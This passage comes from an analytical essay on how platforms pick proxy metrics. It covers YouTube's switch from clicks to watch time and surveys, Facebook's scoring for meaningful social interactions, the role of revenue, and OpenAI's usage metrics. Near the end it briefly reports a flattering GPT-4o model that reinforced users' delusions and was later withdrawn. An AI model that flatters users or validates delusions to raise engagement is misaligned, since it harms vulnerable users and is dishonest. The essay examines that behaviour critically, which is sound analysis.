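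Creators' own accounts support the assumption that they adapt. Hagey and Horwitz report that after Facebook began ranking by MSI in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. A two-week test on users would not have detected the shift.

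### Goals and performance reviews

A launch metric has more influence when employees' pay depends on it too. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how large a bonus should be in cases like the previous section's example of teachers paid by test scores. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus for an extra unit of the measured task is

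bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose an engineer can spend time raising clicks, which the company measures, or making the feed more worthwhile, which it doesn't. An extra hour on clicks is worth 10 to the company, and one on the feed's value is worth 12. If each extra hour on clicks takes half an hour from work on the feed's value, the best bonus per extra hour on clicks is 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4. A company that ignored the feed's value would pay 10 and get too much work on clicks. If an extra hour on the feed's value were worth 20, the best bonus would be zero.

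In a more extreme case, the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and employees care only about their total effort, not how they divide it. Any bonus then draws all their effort to the measured task, so a fixed wage is best. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Many platforms do something similar, with one team for growth and another for content safety and quality. But this protects the second team's work only if its results count at the launch review. Stepanov's team had a separate job, yet its proposal still had to avoid a material loss on the metric that growth depended on.

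Accounts from Facebook and YouTube suggest that both companies gave measured tasks a lot of weight. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar testified for four states in a federal trial in Oakland, where they accuse Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of harming young users. He was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and a contractor working on safety there from 2019 to 2021. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products focused mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. Meta rejects the states' claims and says the evidence will show its commitment to safety. Béjar's direct knowledge ends in 2021.

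He also testified that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking users it suspected were under 13. Yet he called the company "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. If both remarks are right, Meta could have met such a goal but hadn't set one. The states also produced an internal email from 2016 that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

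Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube's company metrics helped determine staff pay as well as the design of the recommendation system. None of these sources gives the size of the bonuses or the exact formula, so they can't show how much the incentives changed where staff put their effort.

Executives can change such incentives. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told a Senate subcommittee in 2021 that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision", in testimony quoted by Election Law Blog. She added that relying on metrics in this way was itself a decision, and held Zuckerberg responsible for it.

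### How a team settles on a target

Teams may adopt a proxy without anyone deciding that it is the right one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. One of them worked with the data science team for six months in 2017. The company wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the team's definition changed as follows:

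1. Staff first disagreed about what made a good lead, then settled on someone whom a particular dealer would finance.
2. Few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team lacked the data to predict them.
3. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads, and only as ranges.
4. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan. A good lead became someone with a score above 500.

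The last step was convenient because it reduced many overlapping ranges to two classes. But many leads fell between 476 and 525, where the model did little better than chance. The team considered buying better data but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. The company eventually halted the project.

Afterwards, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling which people with poor credit had scores above 500, and no longer to the difficulty of defining a good lead. The proxy had replaced the original question for him, even though he had been there when the team chose it. If the system had worked, it would have sent dealers only people with scores above 500, even if those dealers had previously lent to people with lower scores. The company's later data would then have contained few loans that could show the cutoff was wrong.

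This was one project at a company that didn't run a recommender, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in its other projects. A platform with many clicks and few survey answers faces much the same practical pressures.

### The cost of switching

The longer a company uses a metric, the more of its systems depend on it. By April 2019 YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics, according to Bergen and Shaw. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments, and the other was "quality watch time", meant to identify videos that did more than keep people watching. People familiar with the plans said the metrics also affected search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube still hadn't decided how to calculate quality watch time, and a vague new metric is hard to introduce when so many decisions depend on a number.

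Outside businesses also come to depend on the old metric. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, the local news forum Topix lost 53% of its traffic in six months, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Topix's former chief executive said Facebook had been the site's main source of visitors.

A company that changes its target needs new prediction models and dashboards, and may have to repeat much of its search for good ranking weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimating which weights maximise retention takes many large, long-running experiments, so platforms can try only a small share of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but biased because users and sessions differ in unrecorded ways.

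A platform that changes its metric can't compare new results with old ones unless it can calculate the new metric for past experiments. This is often possible when the new metric is another logged action. For example, if the platform has stored how long people watched each video, it can calculate watch time for old tests that it judged by clicks, but it can't go back and ask those users whether the videos were worth their time. Replacing one form of engagement with another is therefore much easier than replacing engagement with survey answers.

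## What happened when YouTube and Facebook changed what they ranked for?

In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks and began ranking them by how long people watched. This was the easier kind of switch, from one logged action to another. YouTube later added surveys. Facebook treated time spent as a major goal until about 2017, then turned to comments, reshares and other interactions between people. Both companies had good reasons to distrust their old measures, but they then found faults in the new ones and took years to act on some of them.

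### From clicks to watch time

By 2011 YouTube was using machine learning to recommend videos that people would click on, and views rose quickly. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of search and recommendations that year, explained in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) why the gain was misleading. Viewers often moved from video to video without finishing them. Someone who wanted footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and click on something else. The system counted each click as a success even when the video disappointed the viewer. Bing's faulty search results had similarly raised the number of queries.

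Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to propose watch time as the goal. He needed six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from a book by the investor John Doerr. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a notice for creators, compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel.

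YouTube made the change on 15 March 2012, and daily views fell by about 20%. Goodrow recalled nearly panicking until he saw that just as many people were visiting and that watch time was rising. Some creators lost much of their advertising income. One, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, told him that he had given up his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage. YouTube stood to gain because people who watch for longer see more adverts.

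There is less evidence about retention. Cunningham and colleagues write that the switch lowered clicks in the short term and raised retention in the long term. They cite *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube, but it mentions only the 20% fall in views. The 2015 interview supports a weaker conclusion, that the number of visitors held steady while they watched more. Neither account compares these viewers with a group that kept the old system.

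More watch time does not prove that viewers were better off, because compulsive videos can lengthen a session as easily as good ones. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube told creators that it took more watching as a sign of happier viewers. The system favoured videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both.

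### The billion-hour goal

Watch time soon became a goal for the whole company. In the autumn of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his lieutenants set a target of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. That was ten times the level then and about a fifth of the time people spent watching television, according to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. The ranking formula and the company goal now depended on the same number, so if the formula raised watch time in a way that served viewers badly, the increase would still count as progress toward the goal.

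Susan Wojcicki kept the goal when she became chief executive in 2014. By July 2015 people were watching more than 500 million hours a day, an unnamed source told Business Insider, and watch time was growing by about 50% a year. Doubling watch time in the remaining eighteen months would require growth of nearly 60% a year.

YouTube reached a billion hours of daily watch time in October 2016. Around that time, a privacy engineer at Google suggested that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, while leaving them on the site. YouTube's policy chief rejected the idea, Bloomberg reported in *Top Takeaways From Bloomberg's Investigation of YouTube* (2019). The engineer said the people who refused had been "deeply wrong". WBUR (2019), quoting the same investigation, dates the refusal to 2016 and notes that YouTube introduced a similar policy in January 2019.

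It is unclear how much watch time YouTube would have lost under the proposal. In his 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that YouTube had no evidence that such "borderline" videos were more engaging than others on average, and that most viewers did not want YouTube to recommend them. Flat-earth videos, for instance, get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. If he is right, YouTube went more than two years without an improvement that would have reduced watch time very little, if at all.

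Bloomberg's reporting gives some reason for doubt. In early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an experimental category, which ranked by engagement among the most popular on the site, alongside music, sport and gaming. But that category differed from borderline content, and a few videos with devoted audiences could account for most of its popularity. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Goodrow gave no figure for the effect on total watch time.

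### Surveys join watch time

Goodrow noticed a flaw in watch time from his own habits. He sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured through surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

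The survey asks people to give one to five stars to a video they have watched. YouTube counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five stars. A model predicts the missing answers, and YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

The table applies the three measures to three videos with invented figures.

| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Minutes watched per click | Viewers giving 4–5 stars | Total minutes | Valued minutes |
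|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man talking about a fight | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Random late-night viewing | 6 | 15 | 30% | 90 | 27 |
| A cookery lesson | 4 | 12 | 80% | 48 | 38 |

The video of the man talking about a fight ranks first by clicks, the late-night video by total minutes watched, and the cookery lesson by valued minutes. But valued watch time still rewards length. If people watched the late-night video for 25 minutes and rated it no better, it would earn 45 valued minutes and beat the cookery lesson. YouTube's actual ranking is more complicated, and Goodrow wrote that it follows no set formula.

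*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system YouTube built to handle several competing objectives. A single model makes several predictions, and what it learns about one can interfere with another. The researchers gave it a set of smaller networks, called experts, and let each prediction use its own mixture of them. People also tend to click on whatever the system has already placed at the top, so a model that learns from those clicks may repeat its own past choices. The researchers added a simpler component to reduce this bias. They reported substantial improvements in recommendation quality.

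Clicks and watch time stayed in the ranking after survey predictions were added. Large video recommenders typically combine several predictions about a viewer's behaviour into one score, as *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes, and a survey prediction is another input to that score.

Surveys were also weak where YouTube most needed them, because loyal fans give high ratings to their favourite creators, including ones whom advertisers and critics find troubling. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike. People who choose to watch such a channel don't represent everyone YouTube might recommend it to. Ratings can also be too low, as when viewers organise to punish a video. Many people disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 because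 they were angry about its policies for creators.

YouTube responded by letting other judgements overrule viewers' ratings. Goodrow wrote that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators now rate how authoritative or misleading such videos are, and YouTube uses a model to extend their ratings to the whole site. In 2021 the company aimed to keep views of recommended borderline videos below 0.5% of all views.

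YouTube's top-level goals changed too, though less clearly. In autumn 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected Wojcicki's proposal for a radical overhaul. According to Bloomberg, her plan might have rewarded creators who thrive on outrage, so rejecting it may have kept YouTube from adopting another bad proxy. By 2019 the company had replaced engagement with "responsible growth" as its core metric, but it had not publicly explained how it measured this.

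YouTube has since continued to describe its aims in terms of viewer satisfaction. Its representative Todd Beaupré said in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do. In February 2026, YouTube's help page explaining recommendations to creators listed two goals for the algorithm, helping people find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. The page included survey answers in a long list of signals but did not indicate how heavily they were weighted.

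That same month Goodrow testified in Los Angeles, where a young woman was suing YouTube and Meta over harm to her mental health. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told the jury, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that treated engagement as a priority. YouTube told creators in 2012 that it picked videos to increase viewing time, so his statement can only be true of the later system. In March the jury found both companies liable, The Next Web reported.

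### Facebook replaces time spent

Facebook's goal in the mid-2010s resembled YouTube's. The same lawyer showed jurors a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to increase the time users spent by 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*. Zuckerberg replied that the company no longer has such goals. In an earlier deposition for a New Mexico case, he had said that time spent was "one of the major engagement goals", but that the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He also conceded that he had at first set employees goals for increasing teenagers' time on the platform.

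In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would shift its focus to helping people interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

Facebook also had a more pressing commercial reason for the change, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff never worked out exactly why, and they feared that users might eventually leave. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, describing an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and saying that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."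 The two motives could coexist, but they would lead to different decisions if a change improved well-being and lost users.

The News Feed team adopted meaningful social interactions (MSI) as its goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the team chose them. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Their answers suggested that who responded mattered more than how they responded. Staff also used experiments that had given some people's posts extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts those people would write as a result. The weights therefore combined estimates of what people found meaningful and what kept them posting.

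These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant, worth 30 points, if it had at least five words or similar units of text. It then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people interacting only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine likes between friends if those counted in full.

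An interaction's score on this scale didn't depend on whether it was pleasant. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that, judging by the internal note, the survey hadn't asked about the content of posts or comments. The team also gave a reshare with enough text the maximum score, although many people surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared.

### What the tests found

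A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch, and that the change was not radical, since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. The main results come from internal documents.

| Outcome | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | Mostly rose in tests in August 2018 | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Comments | Fell more slowly than before | Hagey and Horwitz |
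| Time on the platform | Fell | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Time looking at the News Feed | Rose during 2018 | Metz |
| People reporting the highest satisfaction | 0.5% more than in the holdout | Cunningham and colleagues |
| General well-being | No difference from a six-month holdout, among 100,000 people | Cunningham and colleagues |

The two results for time may not conflict, since people could have spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. If they do conflict, Facebook gave up less of its users' time than Zuckerberg had predicted.

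The gain in satisfaction was tiny. If 20% of users would otherwise have chosen the top answer, a 0.5% increase in their number would raise the share to 20.1%. Other large surveys on whether people were satisfied with the feed, or found it relevant, gave barely significant or non-significant results. In summer 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

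The null result on well-being is more informative than most because the sample was so large. If Facebook divided the 100,000 people equally, the earlier sample-size formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. A substantial average benefit for individual users, which was Zuckerberg's stated reason for the change, is therefore unlikely, as is a substantial average harm. But the comparison would have missed any harm from publishers and parties that became angrier because of MSI, since people in both experimental groups saw their posts.

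### Warnings about reshares and anger

Facebook's researchers noticed the new incentives within a year. In November 2018 one found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, then saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term benefit isn't worth the long-term harm. Political parties in Spain told Facebook they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

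Company researchers were particularly concerned about reshares, writing that "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later identified a specific cause, a part of the formula called downstream MSI. This part raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. This was the boost that Stepanov unsuccessfully asked Zuckerberg to remove in April 2020.

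Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace a similar argument over the angry emoji.

| Period | Points for an angry reaction (a like is 1) | What staff knew or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | One employee suspected that favouring controversial posts would invite spam and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 | The weight was still the same for every emoji |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists linked angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts; managers rejected proposals to cut the weight |
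| 2020, before September | 1.5 | Research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts |
| From September 2020 | 0 | Users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't change |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a reply to Merrill and Oremus, objected that readers would wrongly conclude that Facebook had deliberately favoured anger. The five points applied to every new emoji, including love. Merrill and Oremus's own figures support this objection. People clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for love and 63 billion for likes. At four points each, angry reactions contributed about 1.7 billion points, less than 3% of what likes contributed. That may also be why removing those points had no measurable effect on activity. Angry reactions could still matter a great deal to the few posts that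 attracted most of them.

The proposals required senior managers to accept that Facebook would value some emotions more than others, which may have been a bigger obstacle to this fix than fear of losing engagement. An employee later wrote that "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Public relations also influenced the final weight. In July 2020 staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

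Facebook often set high weights for new features to get people to use them, not to reflect their value to the user. A live video could receive up to 600 times the usual weight, which helped some poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Until the 2020 changes, a one-character comment, such as a full stop, counted for as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

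Posts could also score so high that demoting them had little effect. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, which still puts the post at the top of the feed.

Facebook disputes that MSI caused wider political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with them. Even if both are right, the change could still have made political posts on Facebook more negative, as parties in several countries had told the company's researchers.

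### The retreat from political posts

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put "less emphasis" on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible To Do Well* quotes press reporting on internal documents, according to which Facebook went further and removed those predictions from the ranking of political posts altogether. Backstrom said the company had concluded that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. Surveys had also shown that users wanted less politics in their feeds.

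According to reporting quoted by Election Law Blog, Facebook considered going further and ending all recommendations of political content, but decided against it. Its efforts to reduce political content had led to more user complaints about misinformation and lower donations through its charity fundraisers in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the change. Engagement did not rise, according to Social Media Today. Meta told The Washington Times (2023) that people had wanted to see less politics but still be able to engage with it, and that it had tested several approaches before choosing one.

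The rise in complaints illustrates how a flawed signal can still carry useful information. Similarly, the chronological feeds that researchers tested in 2020 showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Removing predicted comments and shares makes the ranking depend more on the remaining signals, which may be no better for political news.

### Did retention decide the outcome?

Both companies replaced one proxy with another. Retention may have been the real objective throughout, with each company changing its formula only when the change brought people back more often.

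Facebook's history fits this fairly well. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. An internal note that Metz quotes recommended relying less on MSI there and showing more recommended videos, and by September Facebook had identified 11 countries for a mixture of the two. Zuckerberg had introduced MSI partly because he thought passive video was bad for people, but the company brought video back where MSI was reducing the number of users. By early 2019 the ranking team was treating MSI as a means of increasing use. It decided that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better one.

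YouTube fits less well. From 2012 to 2016 its main goal was total watch time, which can rise because more people come back or because each visit lasts longer. Goodrow did check in 2012 that people were still visiting, but a company that cared above all about retention could have set a goal for returning visitors. YouTube's later limit on borderline views is also a company goal, but it doesn't measure use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may adopt such goals to satisfy advertisers, regulators or the press, or for ethical reasons.

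A stronger test would be a case in which a company knowingly accepted a lasting fall in the number of people using its service. None of the changes here clearly qualifies:

- YouTube lost views in 2012 but kept its visitors.
- Facebook expected to lose time spent in 2018 and mostly gained daily users.
- Setting the angry emoji's weight to zero cost Facebook no activity.
- Facebook softened its retreat from politics after users disliked the stronger versions.

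These cases are consistent with the idea that companies reject ranking changes that reduce retention. They don't prove it, because leaked documents and company posts cover only some of the decisions each company made.

A veto of this kind also cannot explain every delay. Facebook kept giving posts points for angry reactions for more than a year after its data scientists had linked those reactions to misinformation, and removing the points did not reduce activity. YouTube may have had a similar opportunity with borderline videos in 2016. In such cases, people inside the company either expected a loss that did not happen or had other reasons to hesitate, and they could have found out which by testing the proposed change.

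The two companies also used surveys differently. YouTube asked people to rate particular videos and used the predicted ratings in its ranking, so a video that people watched to the end could still be ranked lower if they were likely to rate it poorly. Facebook asked which kinds of interaction people valued in general and rewarded those interactions wherever they occurred, so an angry comment counted in a post's favour. In 2020, Facebook tried YouTube's approach for 15 days. It ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

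## How much does dependence on revenue explain?

Facebook and YouTube earn most of their money from advertising, and none of the changes in the last section shows either company knowingly accepting a lasting fall in users. One explanation is that they couldn't afford to. The claim has four steps:

1. Advertisers pay to reach people, and subscribers pay for as long as they stay, so income depends on use.
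2. Managers forecast income from measures of use, such as daily active users, time spent and renewals.
3. A change that lowers those measures also lowers the forecast, so staff can put a price on it.
4. The benefit to users usually has no price, so reviewers weigh a known loss against a vague gain.

Advertising income is the number of users, times visits per user, times adverts per visit, times income per advert. Suppose a platform earns $10 billion a year from advertising and a new ranking formula cuts visits by 0.5%. If nothing else changes, the formula costs $50 million a year, and its supporters may have only a survey result barely distinguishable from noise to justify that loss.

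AI companies also forecast income from use. OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by combining income from current subscriptions with a projection of customers' use over a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "adoption drives revenue", and revenue pays for the computing power behind the next models.

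People who blame revenue for bad proxies may mean any of three things:

- Managers know that a change would serve users better and reject it to protect income.
- Managers never face that choice, because the need for income has shaped which numbers staff collect, and harm to users isn't among them.
- Managers would accept the loss if their rivals did too, but expect to lose users if they move first.

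The remedy depends on why managers keep a flawed proxy. Cheaper measurement would help those who lack the numbers, but it would not change the behavior of those who have them and choose income. Managers who fear their rivals need a rule that binds the whole industry.

### Do managers knowingly choose income?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in 2025 in the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta. "For us, growth is everything," he said. "If you're not growing, you're slowly dying" (May, 2025, *Instagram ‘slowly dying’ as TikTok grew*). In August 2018 he had written to a colleague that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was pushing him to "pull levers now to help make our Q3 expectations". Zuckerberg also wanted Instagram to match Facebook's policies on how many adverts to show. When Instagram surveyed 230,000 users in 2019, their top two complaints were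 about too many adverts.

Investors' expectations clearly affected the product here, but through the number of adverts rather than the ranking formula. Extra adverts earn money even if use doesn't rise, and they probably reduce use. A manager who cared only about the next quarter might keep adding them, and a fall in daily active users is one of the few signals that would give him a reason to stop, so in this case an engagement metric gives users some protection. The survey also doesn't prove that Zuckerberg knew he was making the product worse, since it came after the email. Mosseri and other Meta executives have argued that more adverts needn't spoil the experience if the adverts also become better and more relevant.

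A case at OpenAI comes closer to a deliberate trade of safety for growth. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which flattered users less than the model it replaced and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. Four employees said he told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

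Staff with that goal had a reason to make the model warmer again, even if nobody told them to. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI removed a safeguard to reach the 5%. In the same month, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI gave customers a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. If he was right, OpenAI gave people something they had asked for at little risk, but a count of daily users would not have revealed it if he was mistaken.

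Neither case involves a manager who refused a change for the money despite clearly knowing that it was better for users overall. Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov in 2020 may be closer, since he set his condition before the broader test. But his condition protected a count of interactions, and it is unknown whether he was thinking of revenue.

### Would Instagram earn more if people stayed longer?

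Meta denies that its income gives it a reason to maximise time. Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, made the argument to a Tennessee jury in August 2026, in a trial over whether the company had deceptively designed Instagram to be addictive for young people. MLex (2026) quotes her at length:

1. When someone opens Instagram for a few minutes, the system has fresh adverts and shows more of them.
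2. If the person stays for 30 minutes, Instagram shows fewer adverts in that session, and they become stale.
3. Meta therefore makes less money from the adverts the longer the person stays.

Lyons called it a "misconception" that more time means more advertising income. The first two steps of her argument support a narrower conclusion, that each extra minute earns less than the one before. The table shows the difference using invented prices of one cent for a fresh advert and 0.4 cents for a stale one.

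| Pattern of use | Minutes | Income from adverts | Income per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short visit | 5 | 5 × 1¢ = 5¢ | 1¢ |
| One long visit | 30 | 5 × 1¢ + 10 × 0.4¢ = 9¢ | 0.3¢ |
| Six short visits | 30 | 30 × 1¢ = 30¢ | 1¢ |

The long visit earns less per minute than the short one but more in total. Long visits would reduce total income only if they also did some other harm, such as making people less likely to return or to respond to later adverts. That may happen, but MLex reports no figures from Lyons that would show whether it does.

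If her account of the adverts is accurate, Meta has a strong reason to prefer six short visits to one long one. Meta would then aim for retention, which is another proxy. Her argument is a reason to doubt that advertising makes Instagram maximise minutes, but it doesn't weaken the link between income and use.

She was also describing Instagram in 2026, as a defence witness. Mosseri testified that Instagram's growth "hit a bit of a wall" in mid-2018, after time per person levelled off at 36 minutes. An internal analysis in 2019 attributed 40% of a decline in time spent to the rival app TikTok. Executives were therefore still watching time spent closely after 2017, when Zuckerberg says the company moved its focus to other metrics, but this doesn't show that they were still tuning the algorithm to increase it.

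Lyons added that about 2% of Meta's revenue comes from teenagers. If the share was similarly small in 2016, immediate advertising income can hardly explain why an internal email that year described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". More plausibly, Meta wanted teenagers because they would become adult users, or because it feared losing them to a competitor.

Long-run income can even favour a less engaging formula. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, described in "How do A/B tests and team goals keep a metric in place?", ended with less activity after two years, so a company that wants advertising income for many years should keep those terms. Unless managers want quick results or haven't noticed the problem, dependence on revenue is a poor explanation for flaws that eventually drive people away. It better explains flaws that keep people coming back.

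### Which numbers does a company collect?

OpenAI had little interest in usage figures before it had a popular product. Turley joined in 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, because colleagues used to judging their work by impressive demonstrations asked why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure, and the flattering version of GPT-4o got through its release tests partly because of this measure.

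At that time OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After GPT-5's release, a safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The difficulty of measurement can't fully explain that order of events. Judging whether someone is delusional is harder than counting logins, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes work with more than 90 doctors on ways to evaluate long conversations. But the company produced an estimate within months of deciding that it needed one. By then it had been counting return visits for more than two years, because the people building a business needed that number first.

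This is the best-supported of the three versions, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. But usage figures are also among the easiest data to collect, so a company with no interest in money might start with them too. The firm that sold car dealers leads on borrowers chose a credit score cutoff of 500 because it had the scores, not because that cutoff would earn the most. Revenue also can't be necessary for a bad proxy to last, since schools judge teachers by test results without selling anything, and academic researchers keep using flawed benchmarks (see "Why do shared benchmarks outlast their known flaws?").

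### Do rivals punish whoever moves first?

Turley's October message described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Weeks later, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red", a higher priority level than orange at OpenAI, according to Search Engine Journal. He delayed other projects in a memo so that staff could improve ChatGPT, and Fortune (2025) reported that these projects included advertising. OpenAI was willing to postpone a new source of income to protect its position with users, so near-term revenue was not its only aim.

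The memo, which The Wall Street Journal had obtained, also called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a push for engagement even if it makes the models more sycophantic. The quoted phrases don't specify which signals Altman meant, and they could include complaints and corrections as well as thumbs-up ratings. Still, both measures depend on what users like at the moment they answer, and OpenAI had withdrawn a model seven months earlier because it had relied too heavily on such approval.

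Companies' fear of rivals is well documented, but it is less certain that a company loses users to them when it gives up a proxy. The closest thing to a test is GPT-5, which OpenAI made less flattering. Some users objected, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figure for how many left. Google's progress would have put pressure on OpenAI even without this change.

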